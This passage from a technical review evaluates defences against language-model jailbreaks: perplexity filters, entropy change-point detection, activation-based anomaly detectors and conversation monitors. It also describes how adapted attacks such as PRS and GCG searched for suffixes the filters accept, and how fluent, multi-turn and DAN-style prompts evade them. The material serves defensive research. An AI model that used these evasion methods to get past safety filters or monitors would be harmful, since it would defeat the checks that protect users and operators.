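A table of pairs is a much cruder model of language than a neural network, but looking up a pair takes almost no computation, the score doesn't depend on which model the filter protects, and an analyst can see exactly which pairs caused an alarm. Boreiko and colleagues chose the window length partly by testing it on 95 existing GCG suffixes, none of which passed, so good results against ordinary GCG are partly due to the design.

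### Searching only among prompts that pass

Jain and colleagues had added a perplexity penalty to GCG's search, so it could trade fluency against success. Boreiko and colleagues instead made the filter a strict limit, so their adapted attacks discard any candidate it would flag and continue with the rest. In Wagner and Soto's terms, these attacks search only within *A*, the set of inputs the detector accepts, for a member of *M*, the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal.

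They adapted five attacks in this way:

- GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix.
- PRS puts the request inside a prewritten template and improves a suffix by random changes.
- AutoDAN evolves variants of jailbreaks that people wrote.
- BEAST builds a suffix out of tokens that a language model finds likely.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request.

The first two normally produce gibberish, while the other three aim for readable text.

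The test used 300 harmful requests and ten open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The attacker knew exactly how the filter worked. An adapted attack counted as a success only if the filter accepted the prompt and a judge model classified the answer to it as harmful. Jain and colleagues had not reported how often both happened. The judge was also more reliable than their list of refusal phrases. On 2,000 answers labelled by people, it missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly classified 4% of the others as harmful.

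The following table gives the average attack success rate over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all the gibberish from attackers who ignored it, but adapting the attacks to the filter restored most of their success. If Boreiko and colleagues had tested only the original attacks, they would have concluded that the filter eliminated the strongest of them.

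The filter's effect varied by model. The success rate of PRS fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, by about 15 percentage points on two other models, and by five points or less on the remaining seven. The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the filter. On Gemma-7B, the most resistant model, PRS succeeded 46% of the time without the filter and 45% with it. Newer models were not reliably safer, since adapted PRS succeeded 96% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B.

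### Gibberish with familiar pairs

The adapted suffixes still look like nonsense to a person. On Llama-2-7B, adaptation lowered the median word-pair perplexity of PRS's suffixes from about 12 million to about 36,000, only just under the filter's threshold.

Llama 2 itself gave the adapted suffixes a median perplexity of about 56,000, down from 784,000. A filter that used Llama 2's perplexity with a threshold of 5,000 would probably have caught most of them. The attack had matched little beyond the features measured by the detector it was adapting to, much as a polymorphic blending attack matches byte frequencies while the packet still contains an exploit.

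Unlike the blending attacker, the suffix attacker also has no fixed content to preserve in the suffix, so the search can replace any token there as long as the model still complies.

Because the filter consists of counts, Boreiko and colleagues could trace where the accepted pairs came from. On most models they examined, GCG and PRS relied on pairs from computer code. On Llama-2-7B, adapted GCG used pairs from Reddit far more often than their share of the corpus would suggest. A filter for a general assistant has to accept code and informal writing because people send both, and this gives the attacker more pairs to use.

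### A language model's own perplexity as the limit

The filters of 2023 used a neural language model's perplexity, so success against a word-pair filter alone would have shown little about them. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted PRS to a windowed filter based on Llama-2-7B's own perplexity, again with a threshold that passed 99.9% of harmless text. They used 50 of the requests.

| Limit on the prompt | Attack success rate | Median computation (arithmetic operations) |
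|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2's perplexity, in windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The better model of language did not reduce the success rate any further, but it increased the computation needed for the attack, since the attacker has to run the language model on each candidate to see whether it passes. The attack took about 6.8 times as much computation as one with no filter, compared with 1.5 times for word pairs. On a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the attacks in the three rows would take about 6, 9 and 39 minutes. Every prompt the attack found under the windowed limit also passed a limit on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

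These measures of attack effort leave out the work that went into PRS's template and starting suffix, which the attacker gets ready-made. But Boreiko and colleagues shortened the search against the language-model filter to save computation, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

They argue that perplexity from a language model gives a false sense of security, because a researcher with limited resources may mistake a resource-intensive attack for an impossible one. That seems right as a warning about how to interpret failed attacks. Making attacks need more resources still helps a defender somewhat, particularly against people who attack many models or requests, but a sevenfold increase is a modest benefit.

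### What changes in the 2023 conclusion

Jain and colleagues thought their filter held up against an informed attacker because a search over discrete tokens could not satisfy two goals at once. That explanation no longer holds, because PRS satisfied both goals on most requests, including against a windowed filter of the kind they tested and on a model with much stronger safety training than Vicuna.

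A better optimiser is only part of the reason. GCG, which Jain and colleagues had also used, kept most of its success when it searched only among candidates the filter accepted, with its success rate on Vicuna-13B falling from 70% to 60%. This suggests that replacing the penalty with a strict limit helped. However, this result is for the word-pair filter, and Boreiko and colleagues did not report one for GCG against a language model's perplexity, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method of adaptation.

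The 2023 windowed filter also used a stricter threshold, which flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, whereas Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1%. Some of the attacks that passed their filter in 2025 might have failed under the stricter threshold.

### Whether the filter was too lenient

A threshold that passes 99.9% of real text could be too lenient for a fair test of the filter. The word-pair threshold is above 32,000, the perplexity of a model that guesses at random among all of Llama 2's tokens.

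Boreiko and colleagues tried stricter thresholds on Llama-2-7B with the same number of requests. When the filter passed only 95% of real text, PRS succeeded at most about 25% of the time, compared with 62% at the usual setting. The objection that a stricter filter stops many more adapted attacks is therefore correct for this model.

But on a million harmless prompts a day, flagging 5% instead of 0.1% raises the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 50,000. Even the 0.1% rate may be too low an estimate for long documents. The harmless instructions used to check the threshold averaged 30 tokens, and a longer prompt has more windows, any one of which can trigger the filter.

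The filter is also much stricter in some other languages than in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and tested them at the filter's usual threshold. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals but 69% of the Finnish translations, 52% of the Polish, 38% of the French, 29% of the German and none of the Chinese or Korean. A stricter threshold could only increase these rates. An operator with users across Europe would need separate thresholds or a more balanced corpus.

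Perplexity also varies widely between harmless inputs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured it in ten-token windows before and after BEAST attacks. The attack raised the highest windowed perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples, and the examples differed so much from each other that any single threshold would have caused many errors. The sample is small, but it illustrates why tightening the threshold is a poor way to catch attacks that barely change perplexity.

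The result for Llama-2-7B may also overstate how much a strict filter helps on other models, since the filter reduced PRS's success most on this one. Boreiko and colleagues tested prompts made for Llama-2-7B at several filter thresholds on six larger models, including GPT-4o. Even the prompts made at stricter thresholds remained highly successful on most of these models. So some prompts that passed a strict filter but failed on Llama-2-7B worked on another model.

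There is still a good case for running a lenient filter, although it is unreliable against attackers who have studied it. It stops people who copy a published gibberish suffix without adapting it, using a simple table lookup and raising about one false alarm per thousand short English prompts. It also forces more capable attackers to learn how the filter works and to spend more computation. Boreiko and colleagues themselves suggest that providers could improve safety by limiting perplexity. Inoue and Somayaji make a similar case for firewalls and virus scanners.

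### Attacks designed to be fluent

Fluency-constrained attacks are designed to keep their prompts readable from the start. Some have a language model rewrite the request, some modify existing human-written text, and others build a suffix from likely tokens. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, these attacks did worse against a fluency filter than gibberish attacks adapted to it. With the filter in place, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR had average success rates between 10% and 19%, while PRS, an adapted gibberish attack, averaged 82%.

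The three fluent attacks were weak even without the filter, at least against models with protective instructions, and the filter hardly affected them. One plausible explanation is that a search for readable prompts rules out a vast number of candidates that the filter would have accepted, whereas an attacker who knows the filter has to rule out only the candidates it rejects.

How much the filter catches also depends on its design. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a lenient perplexity filter left PAIR's success rate at 57% and that of TAP, a related rewriting attack, at 76%. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) found in *LatentBreak* that a windowed filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5% stopped nearly all unadapted suffix attacks and many of PAIR's and TAP's prompts, but barely affected their own fluent attack. A prompt can thus read well overall and still contain a short stretch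 improbable enough for a windowed filter to flag.

Other recent work suggests that it has become easier to make attacks both fluent and successful. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that, of four older attacks tested under a windowed filter, only the one that included fluency in its search still worked, with a 26% success rate. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes automatically generated attacks with about the same perplexity as ordinary harmless prompts. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a fluent attack that kept its full success rate under a whole-prompt limit strict enough to reject 10% of harmless prompts. It succeeded 85% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 71% on Llama-3-70B, while no GCG prompt succeeded under that limit.

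The ranking in Boreiko and colleagues' study may therefore be out of date. Their three fluent attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The newer attacks succeeded far more often, although the studies used different requests and instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Stricter thresholds also offer less protection against the newer attacks, at least when the filter scores the prompt as a whole.

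### Why detection may be nearly as hard as classification

Research on images had already given reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, the latter a co-author of the 2002 mimicry paper, examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier and bypassed all ten. Tramèr (2021) made a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

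Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject inputs. The detector is robust at distance ε around an input *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered input within ε of *x*. To be robust, a classifier that cannot reject has to label all of those inputs correctly, which seems much harder.

He proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input *z*, which may be an altered version of *x*, the classifier works as follows:

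1. It runs the detector on *z*. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects *z*, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

Suppose *z* is within ε/2 of the original *x*. The search must find an input that the detector accepts, because *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of *z*, and therefore within ε of *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and did not reject the input, so the input's label must be correct.

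The proof resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector robust at ε. In this sense, detection is easier than classification by only a factor of two in distance.

Both constructions have to search every input within some distance, which is infeasible for a neural network. Under the theorem, an efficient detector could therefore still exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. If so, even an impractical classifier with much better robustness would be surprising. Unlike the theorem, this part of the argument is a judgement about the state of the field.

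Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 image detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best existing classifier achieved 30% at that size. Tramèr thought this gap arose mainly because most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. By contrast, among defences with mathematical guarantees, the best detector and the best classifier had similar accuracy at the distances the theorem compares (37% and 39%).

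Rejection can still be useful within these limits. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applied Tramèr's results to methods that combine rejection with access to the test inputs, and showed that these methods can need fewer training examples. Tramèr's definition does not penalize rejecting altered inputs, but *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) added a penalty for it. This penalty matters for a prompt filter because a harmless prompt with a spelling mistake is also an altered input.

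The theorem applies less neatly to jailbreaks than to images. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which says that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The number of token insertions, deletions and replacements is such a distance, so the theorem could cover attacks that make at most a fixed number of edits. But attackers can make as many edits as they like, rewriting the whole request or surrounding it with pages of other text, and there is no agreed measure of how far a prompt has moved from its original meaning.

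Tramèr's result therefore gives reason to doubt a simple filter that appears to stop every small change to a prompt while the model behind it remains easy to fool, but it does not prove that perplexity filters must fail. For the 2023 filters, the adapted attacks showed that this doubt was justified.

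## Filters that look for a shift inside the prompt or the model

A perplexity filter compares a prompt with ordinary text. A distribution-shift filter can instead compare the later part of a prompt with the earlier part, since even a fluent adversarial suffix may introduce a shift partway through. Other distribution-shift filters look for a shift in the protected model's internal state.

### How CPD Online works

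Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe a detector called CPD Online, where CPD stands for change-point detection. It measures how uncertain the model is about each token of the prompt just before that token arrives. This uncertainty is the next-token entropy,

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* that could come next.

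Surprisal depends on which token came next, whereas entropy is the surprisal the model expects on average before seeing that token. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 3 nats, and if only two are, it is about 0.7. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that ordinary requests have about the same entropy as the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Optimised suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high. Their intuition is that an attacker who wants fluent text needs places where many next tokens are plausible, which are the places where entropy is high.

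The detector works in four steps:

1. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, *μ*. It also takes the median distance from *μ* and multiplies it by 1.4826 to get a scale, *σ*, which would equal the standard deviation if the values followed a normal distribution. Medians keep a few odd tokens from distorting the baseline.
2. It converts the entropy at each token of the user's message into a standardised score, *Z*ₜ = (*H*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*.
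3. It keeps a running total that can never fall below zero, *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *k*). The constant *k*, called the slack, is the amount by which a score can exceed the baseline without adding to the total.
4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

The last two steps form a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Like pH's count of recent mismatches, it lets small signs add up, but its total falls as soon as the scores drop.

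Suppose the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. The table compares two messages. The first has one spike followed by scores of −1, and the second has a score of 1 throughout.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, one spike | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
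| Running total | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The spike decays to zero within two tokens, while the steady score raises the alarm at the eighth. A filter that flagged any single score above 2 would flag the spike and miss the steady score. The detector also estimates where the suffix began by going back to the last token at which the total was zero. In the steady example, it correctly identifies the first token.

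The highest running total equals the largest sum of *Z*ₜ − *k* over any unbroken stretch of the message. CUSUM is therefore much like a windowed filter that adjusts its window length to fit the suffix and adds scores instead of averaging them. Ordinary text before the suffix doesn't dilute the total.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the slack to zero in their main experiments. The threshold they show for Llama-2-7B is 43.9, far higher than in the example. If the total starts from zero, a 20-token suffix has to average about 2.2 per token to reach that threshold. A five-token suffix, like the shortest ones that Jain and colleagues tried, would have to average nearly 9, so CPD would probably miss most of those at this setting.

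### Attacks and harmless prompts with the same perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks for each of six open models, and each attack appends an optimised suffix to a harmful request. GCG produced 200 of the suffixes, some of them also optimised to evade the guard model Llama Guard, and BEAST produced 100. Another 312 come from AdvPrompter, which trains a small language model to write suffixes. AutoDAN-HGA, a version of the evolutionary attack in Boreiko and colleagues' study, produced 200. The last 200 come from a separate method, also named AutoDAN, that writes a readable suffix one token at a time.

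Alshaalan and Rodrigues then chose 1,012 harmless prompts for each model, half from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of instructions, so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity ranked attacks and harmless prompts about as well as chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, was between 0.46 and 0.51. The matching caused this result, so it doesn't measure how well perplexity works on ordinary traffic.

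The table below compares CPD with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model, chosen from windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Model | Windowed filter, F1 | CPD, F1 | Windowed filter, AUROC | CPD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
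| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD did modestly better on most models. On a set that is half attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so all of these scores are closer to that baseline than they may look.

The false-positive rate is the larger problem. On Llama-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts that CPD flagged were harmless. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that CPD caught roughly 84% of the attacks and flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts. Boreiko and colleagues set their filter to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts in the CPD test were unusually difficult to classify, so the rate on everyday traffic might be lower, but an operator could not block every flagged prompt if the rate were anywhere near 22%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using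 CPD as a first stage to select prompts for a guard model to check.

CPD's advantage grew when the harmless prompts had higher perplexity. In a separate test with 724 attacks on Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues first used harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, then others with about three times the perplexity. They chose the threshold with the best F1 each time.

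| Harmless prompts | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same perplexity as attacks | CPD | 84% | 29% |
| Same perplexity as attacks | 15-token window | 82% | 37% |
| Three times the perplexity | CPD | 84% | 18% |
| Three times the perplexity | 15-token window | 100% | 99% |

In the last row, the windowed filter could no longer separate the two groups, so its best result came from flagging nearly everything. CPD may have done better because text can be improbable throughout without the model's uncertainty rising partway through. This difference matters for services whose users often write in several languages or paste in technical documents.

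Like the token-level method of Hu et al., CPD indicates which part of a prompt is suspicious. On Llama-2-7B, when it flagged an attack, it always did so inside the suffix. Windowed filters often raised the alarm earlier, or on a window that covered both the end of the request and the start of the suffix.

### Accumulation matters more than entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested separately how much the running total and the choice of entropy contributed. On Llama-2-7B, the F1 scores were as follows:

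| Quantity measured at each token | Highest single token | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Accumulation added 14 points with surprisal and 12 with entropy, and surprisal did better than entropy under both methods. The best detector in the comparison therefore used the same quantity as a perplexity filter and differed only in how it combined the values. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still preferred entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline, which they say surprisal lacks.

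This result suggests that the perplexity filters of 2023 did poorly on fluent suffixes partly because of how they averaged over tokens. A suffix may be only slightly less predictable than normal text at each token, and a short window has too few tokens to distinguish that difference from chance. A long window includes more evidence but also more of the harmless request, and 20-token windows did worst on nearly every model.

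Prompt length may account for some of the improvement. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts on perplexity rather than length, and a longer prompt gives the running total more tokens over which to rise. The concern is greater for a variant with a slack of −0.5, because its total rises by half a point per token even when entropy stays at the baseline. This variant had a higher F1 than the standard version on all six models.

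CUSUM is optimal in a certain sense if the observations are independent and the scores are likelihood ratios. Neither condition holds for a prompt, since each token depends on earlier ones and entropy is only a rough sign that the text has changed. The theory therefore doesn't establish how well CUSUM should work here, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat it as a heuristic.

### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

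CPD needs no training, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose its threshold using labelled attacks. To see how much this helped, they set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested on that family, repeating this for each family in pools of three, four and five. CPD lost its advantage over windowed perplexity, with average F1 scores of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48.

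These scores are much lower than the earlier ones partly because each test had at most 312 attacks for 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lower the scores more. With 200 attacks, the detection rates implied for Llama-2-7B would give an F1 of about 0.57. The comparison also favoured windowed perplexity somewhat, because the researchers picked its best window for each test afterwards. Even so, an operator who does not know which attack is coming has little reason to expect CPD to catch more than a windowed filter.

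None of the attacks tried to keep the entropy score low. The fluent ones were optimised for low perplexity, and some GCG suffixes were optimised to evade Llama Guard, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues only mention the possibility of an attacker who minimises entropy shifts. We therefore don't know how far CPD's detection rate would fall under an adaptive attack, or how difficult such an attack would be. Boreiko and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their perplexity filters also looked strong until the attacks were adapted to them.

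CPD would arguably be harder to evade. Low entropy means few plausible next tokens, so an attacker who has to keep entropy low while staying fluent has fewer suffixes to choose from. At 1 nat per token, there are only about 500 million plausible suffixes of 20 tokens, compared with about 10²⁶ at 3 nats.

But the attacker can write a longer suffix. At 1 nat per token, a 60-token suffix again allows 10²⁶ possibilities, and if the entropy stays below the baseline, the running total doesn't build up however long the suffix is. The attacker also doesn't need a second model to compute the score, because entropy comes from the same calculation that shows how the target model responds. Experiments are needed to find out whether enough of these suffixes would work as jailbreaks.

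### Profiles of a model's internal activations

CPD uses the model's next-token predictions. Other detectors use its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often around 30 or 40, and each layer produces several thousand numbers. A detector can record these numbers on harmless prompts and flag a new prompt if its numbers are too far from the usual values.

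Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector of this kind from only 200 harmless examples. It looks at the last token of the prompt and measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next. If *δ*ᵢ is the change in the *i*th number, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that change on the harmless examples, the layer's score is

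*s* = √( Σ ((*δ*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)² ).

As in PAYL, dividing by the normal variation gives more weight to small changes in normally steady features. The detector then combines the scores from all layers, accounting for which layers usually vary together. It classifies the prompt before the model writes anything and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested it on 200 GCG prompts, 50 softer role-play prompts and 50 prompts of the "DAN" type, which tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI. The detector flagged between 92% and 100% of the DAN prompts. The other results varied more:

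| Model | GCG prompts flagged | Role-play prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5% | 62% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 100% | 22% |

The role-play results are encouraging because a perplexity filter would have little to detect in such prompts. But the false-positive rates exceed the 10% that Min and colleagues were aiming for. They attribute this to the small number of examples.

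It is less clear what the detector responds to. Min and colleagues also gave it harmful requests with no jailbreak, and it flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B but 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. On the larger model, the subject of a request alone may have made it look unusual. The GCG and DAN prompts caused their largest deviations in the first few layers, which Min and colleagues link to odd token patterns. If that is right, GCG suffixes may stand out for much the same reason that they have high perplexity. The test included no fluent optimised suffixes, so it does not show whether the detector would flag those too.

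A network may also produce nearly the same activations for two kinds of input if the distinction between them didn't matter in training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this is why a distance-based detector scored many unusual datasets as similar to the training data.

Min and colleagues left testing prompts adapted to their detector for future work. Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that adapted attacks have bypassed outlier detectors on raw activations. But they also report that their own detector, which compares several layers, held the best adapted attack to a 7% success rate at 13 times the computation.

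### Harmless inputs from unfamiliar domains

A detector built on harmless examples can only recognise the kinds of harmless input it has seen. Min and colleagues found that a profile built from general instructions did not work for e-mail or questions about code, so each use needed its own examples.

Published results can hide this problem if the harmless test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained on about 40,000 safe prompts, using three text-embedding models instead of the protected model's activations. On one collection of offensive language, the filter caught 95% of the harmful examples while flagging only 2% of the harmless ones. But the harmless examples came from the same collections of instructions as the training data, so differences in style between the harmless and harmful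 datasets may have made the task easier. The filter also made fewer mistakes than older methods on harmless prompts that look harmful, which suggests that style doesn't fully explain its performance.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) describes a detector that compares a model's activations with those from safe examples. It converts the activations into 16,384 features, of which only a small fraction are active at once, and sorts about 165,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. These clusters are similar to the separate profiles that PAYL kept for different ports and packet lengths. The detector scores a new example by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are most often active. It reads the activations at the end of the model's answer, so it can stop an answer from reaching the user but does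 not screen the prompt beforehand.

The next table gives the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-positive rate, for this detector and for a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. The last two columns give the share of harmless examples flagged, before and after a correction that uses a small labelled sample, in two unfamiliar collections, one of sentence completions and one of conversations with an assistant.

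| Model | Unsafe caught, anomaly detector | Unsafe caught, classifier | Unfamiliar harmless flagged, before | Unfamiliar harmless flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 29% | 88% | 92% | 0.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 96% | 73% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46% | 91% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 96% | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 54% | 95% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26% | 94% | 62% | 2.6% |

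The classifier did far better on kinds of harm it had seen in training. An anomaly detector should have the advantage on new kinds, but before the correction the detector also flagged much unfamiliar harmless material as dangerous. On Qwen3-8B, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate would have produced a rate of 83% on the unfamiliar harmless material.

The correction works because unfamiliar harmless examples and unsafe ones fall mostly into different clusters. On each model, between one and three clusters held half of the unfamiliar harmless examples, and between two and nine others held half of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of each group and used the sample to rescale each cluster's scores. The rescaling also greatly improved detection of unsafe examples.

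However, one per cent of the unsafe examples is still about 3,000, and a detector that relies on them is no longer purely an anomaly detector. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test data, so an operator may have to label new examples if users start submitting a different kind of material.

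## Harmful prompts that are already fluent, and injected documents

Many jailbreaks can pass a fluency filter without being disguised because people wrote them in ordinary language. The request may be part of a story, or the attacker may spread it over several harmless-looking questions. In Wagner and Soto's terms, a prompt like this belongs to both *A* and *M* from the start. Similarly, PAYL missed a fake e-mail whose text was unremarkable, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

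### An audit with public jailbreaks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences, including a perplexity filter, against fluent jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a workstation, without the moderation that commercial services add. The filter used ten-token windows and five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records (100 prompts × 6 models × 5 thresholds). It flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

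The figure of 3,000 makes the result look more precise than it is. A perplexity filter scores only the prompt, so if the scoring model stayed the same, each prompt got the same score for all six models. A prompt that passes at the strictest threshold also passes at the other four. In that case, the result is zero detections in 100 prompts, which is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 4%.

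The result is also nearly true by definition, because Pratap and colleagues set out to study only jailbreaks whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary text. They report no perplexity values for their prompts. They also report no test of the same filter on GCG suffixes, which would have shown that it could flag something.

The table gives the attack success rates of such prompts, first as single prompts with and without the perplexity filter, and then in four-turn conversations.

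| Model | Single prompt, no filter | Single prompt, perplexity filter | Four turns, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% | 56% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% | 60% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Four of the six models refused every prompt, even without a filter. For these prompts, an operator would therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by adding any of the defences in the audit.

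The filter cannot explain the differences between the first two columns, because it never flagged anything. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed in one run and fail in the next. The judge, a guard model called Llama Guard 3, may also have made mistakes. Three people checked some of its labels, but the paper gives no error rate. Or the researchers may have run the two conditions differently. They mention that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, but don't explain how this fits with zero detections.

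This unexplained variation also weakens the audit's finding about SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence caused the increase. But the rate on the same model moved by 13 points under a filter that did nothing, so a 14-point change is weak evidence that SmoothLLM had any effect.

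The attackers in the audit did not know which defence they faced. This hardly matters for the perplexity filter, since an attacker whose prompt already passes has no need to change it. It matters more for the four models that refused everything, because the prompts were already public and the models' developers may have trained against similar ones.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

The multi-turn attacks divide a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent. After every turn, a monitor scored the whole conversation so far and added the evidence to a CUSUM, the kind of running total that CPD Online also uses. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those (about 12%). DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, was jailbroken most often.

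The monitor also flagged 15% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which Pratap and colleagues call false positives. Those conversations seem to have been failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so the rate for ordinary users could be quite different.

The monitor's developers had reported 93% success on their own benchmark, where, according to the audit, the individual questions were more suspicious. The audit's version of the monitor may also explain part of the gap. The original design did not specify how to accumulate evidence, so the auditors supplied the CUSUM rule. A keyword list scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, and the paper reports only the combined result. A keyword list is bound to miss paraphrased requests, so the language model may have done better than 12%.

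### Treating fluency as a warning sign

Human-written jailbreaks are often long as well as fluent. A second check in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses this by dividing a prompt's length by its perplexity and flagging the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Long, predictable prompts therefore score high, whereas an ordinary fluency filter would pass them.

On NVIDIA's test data, this check caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, it would catch about 31 of them and flag about 7,400 harmless prompts. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives, it found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. So the check tends to flag long, careful instructions. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering, where such prompts are less common.

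### Injected e-mails

A filter might do better on documents than on prompts. A chatbot's users can ask about anything, but the e-mails in an inbox or the reports in a company archive are probably more alike. The operator can also score a document separately from the user's request and set the threshold using other documents of the same kind.

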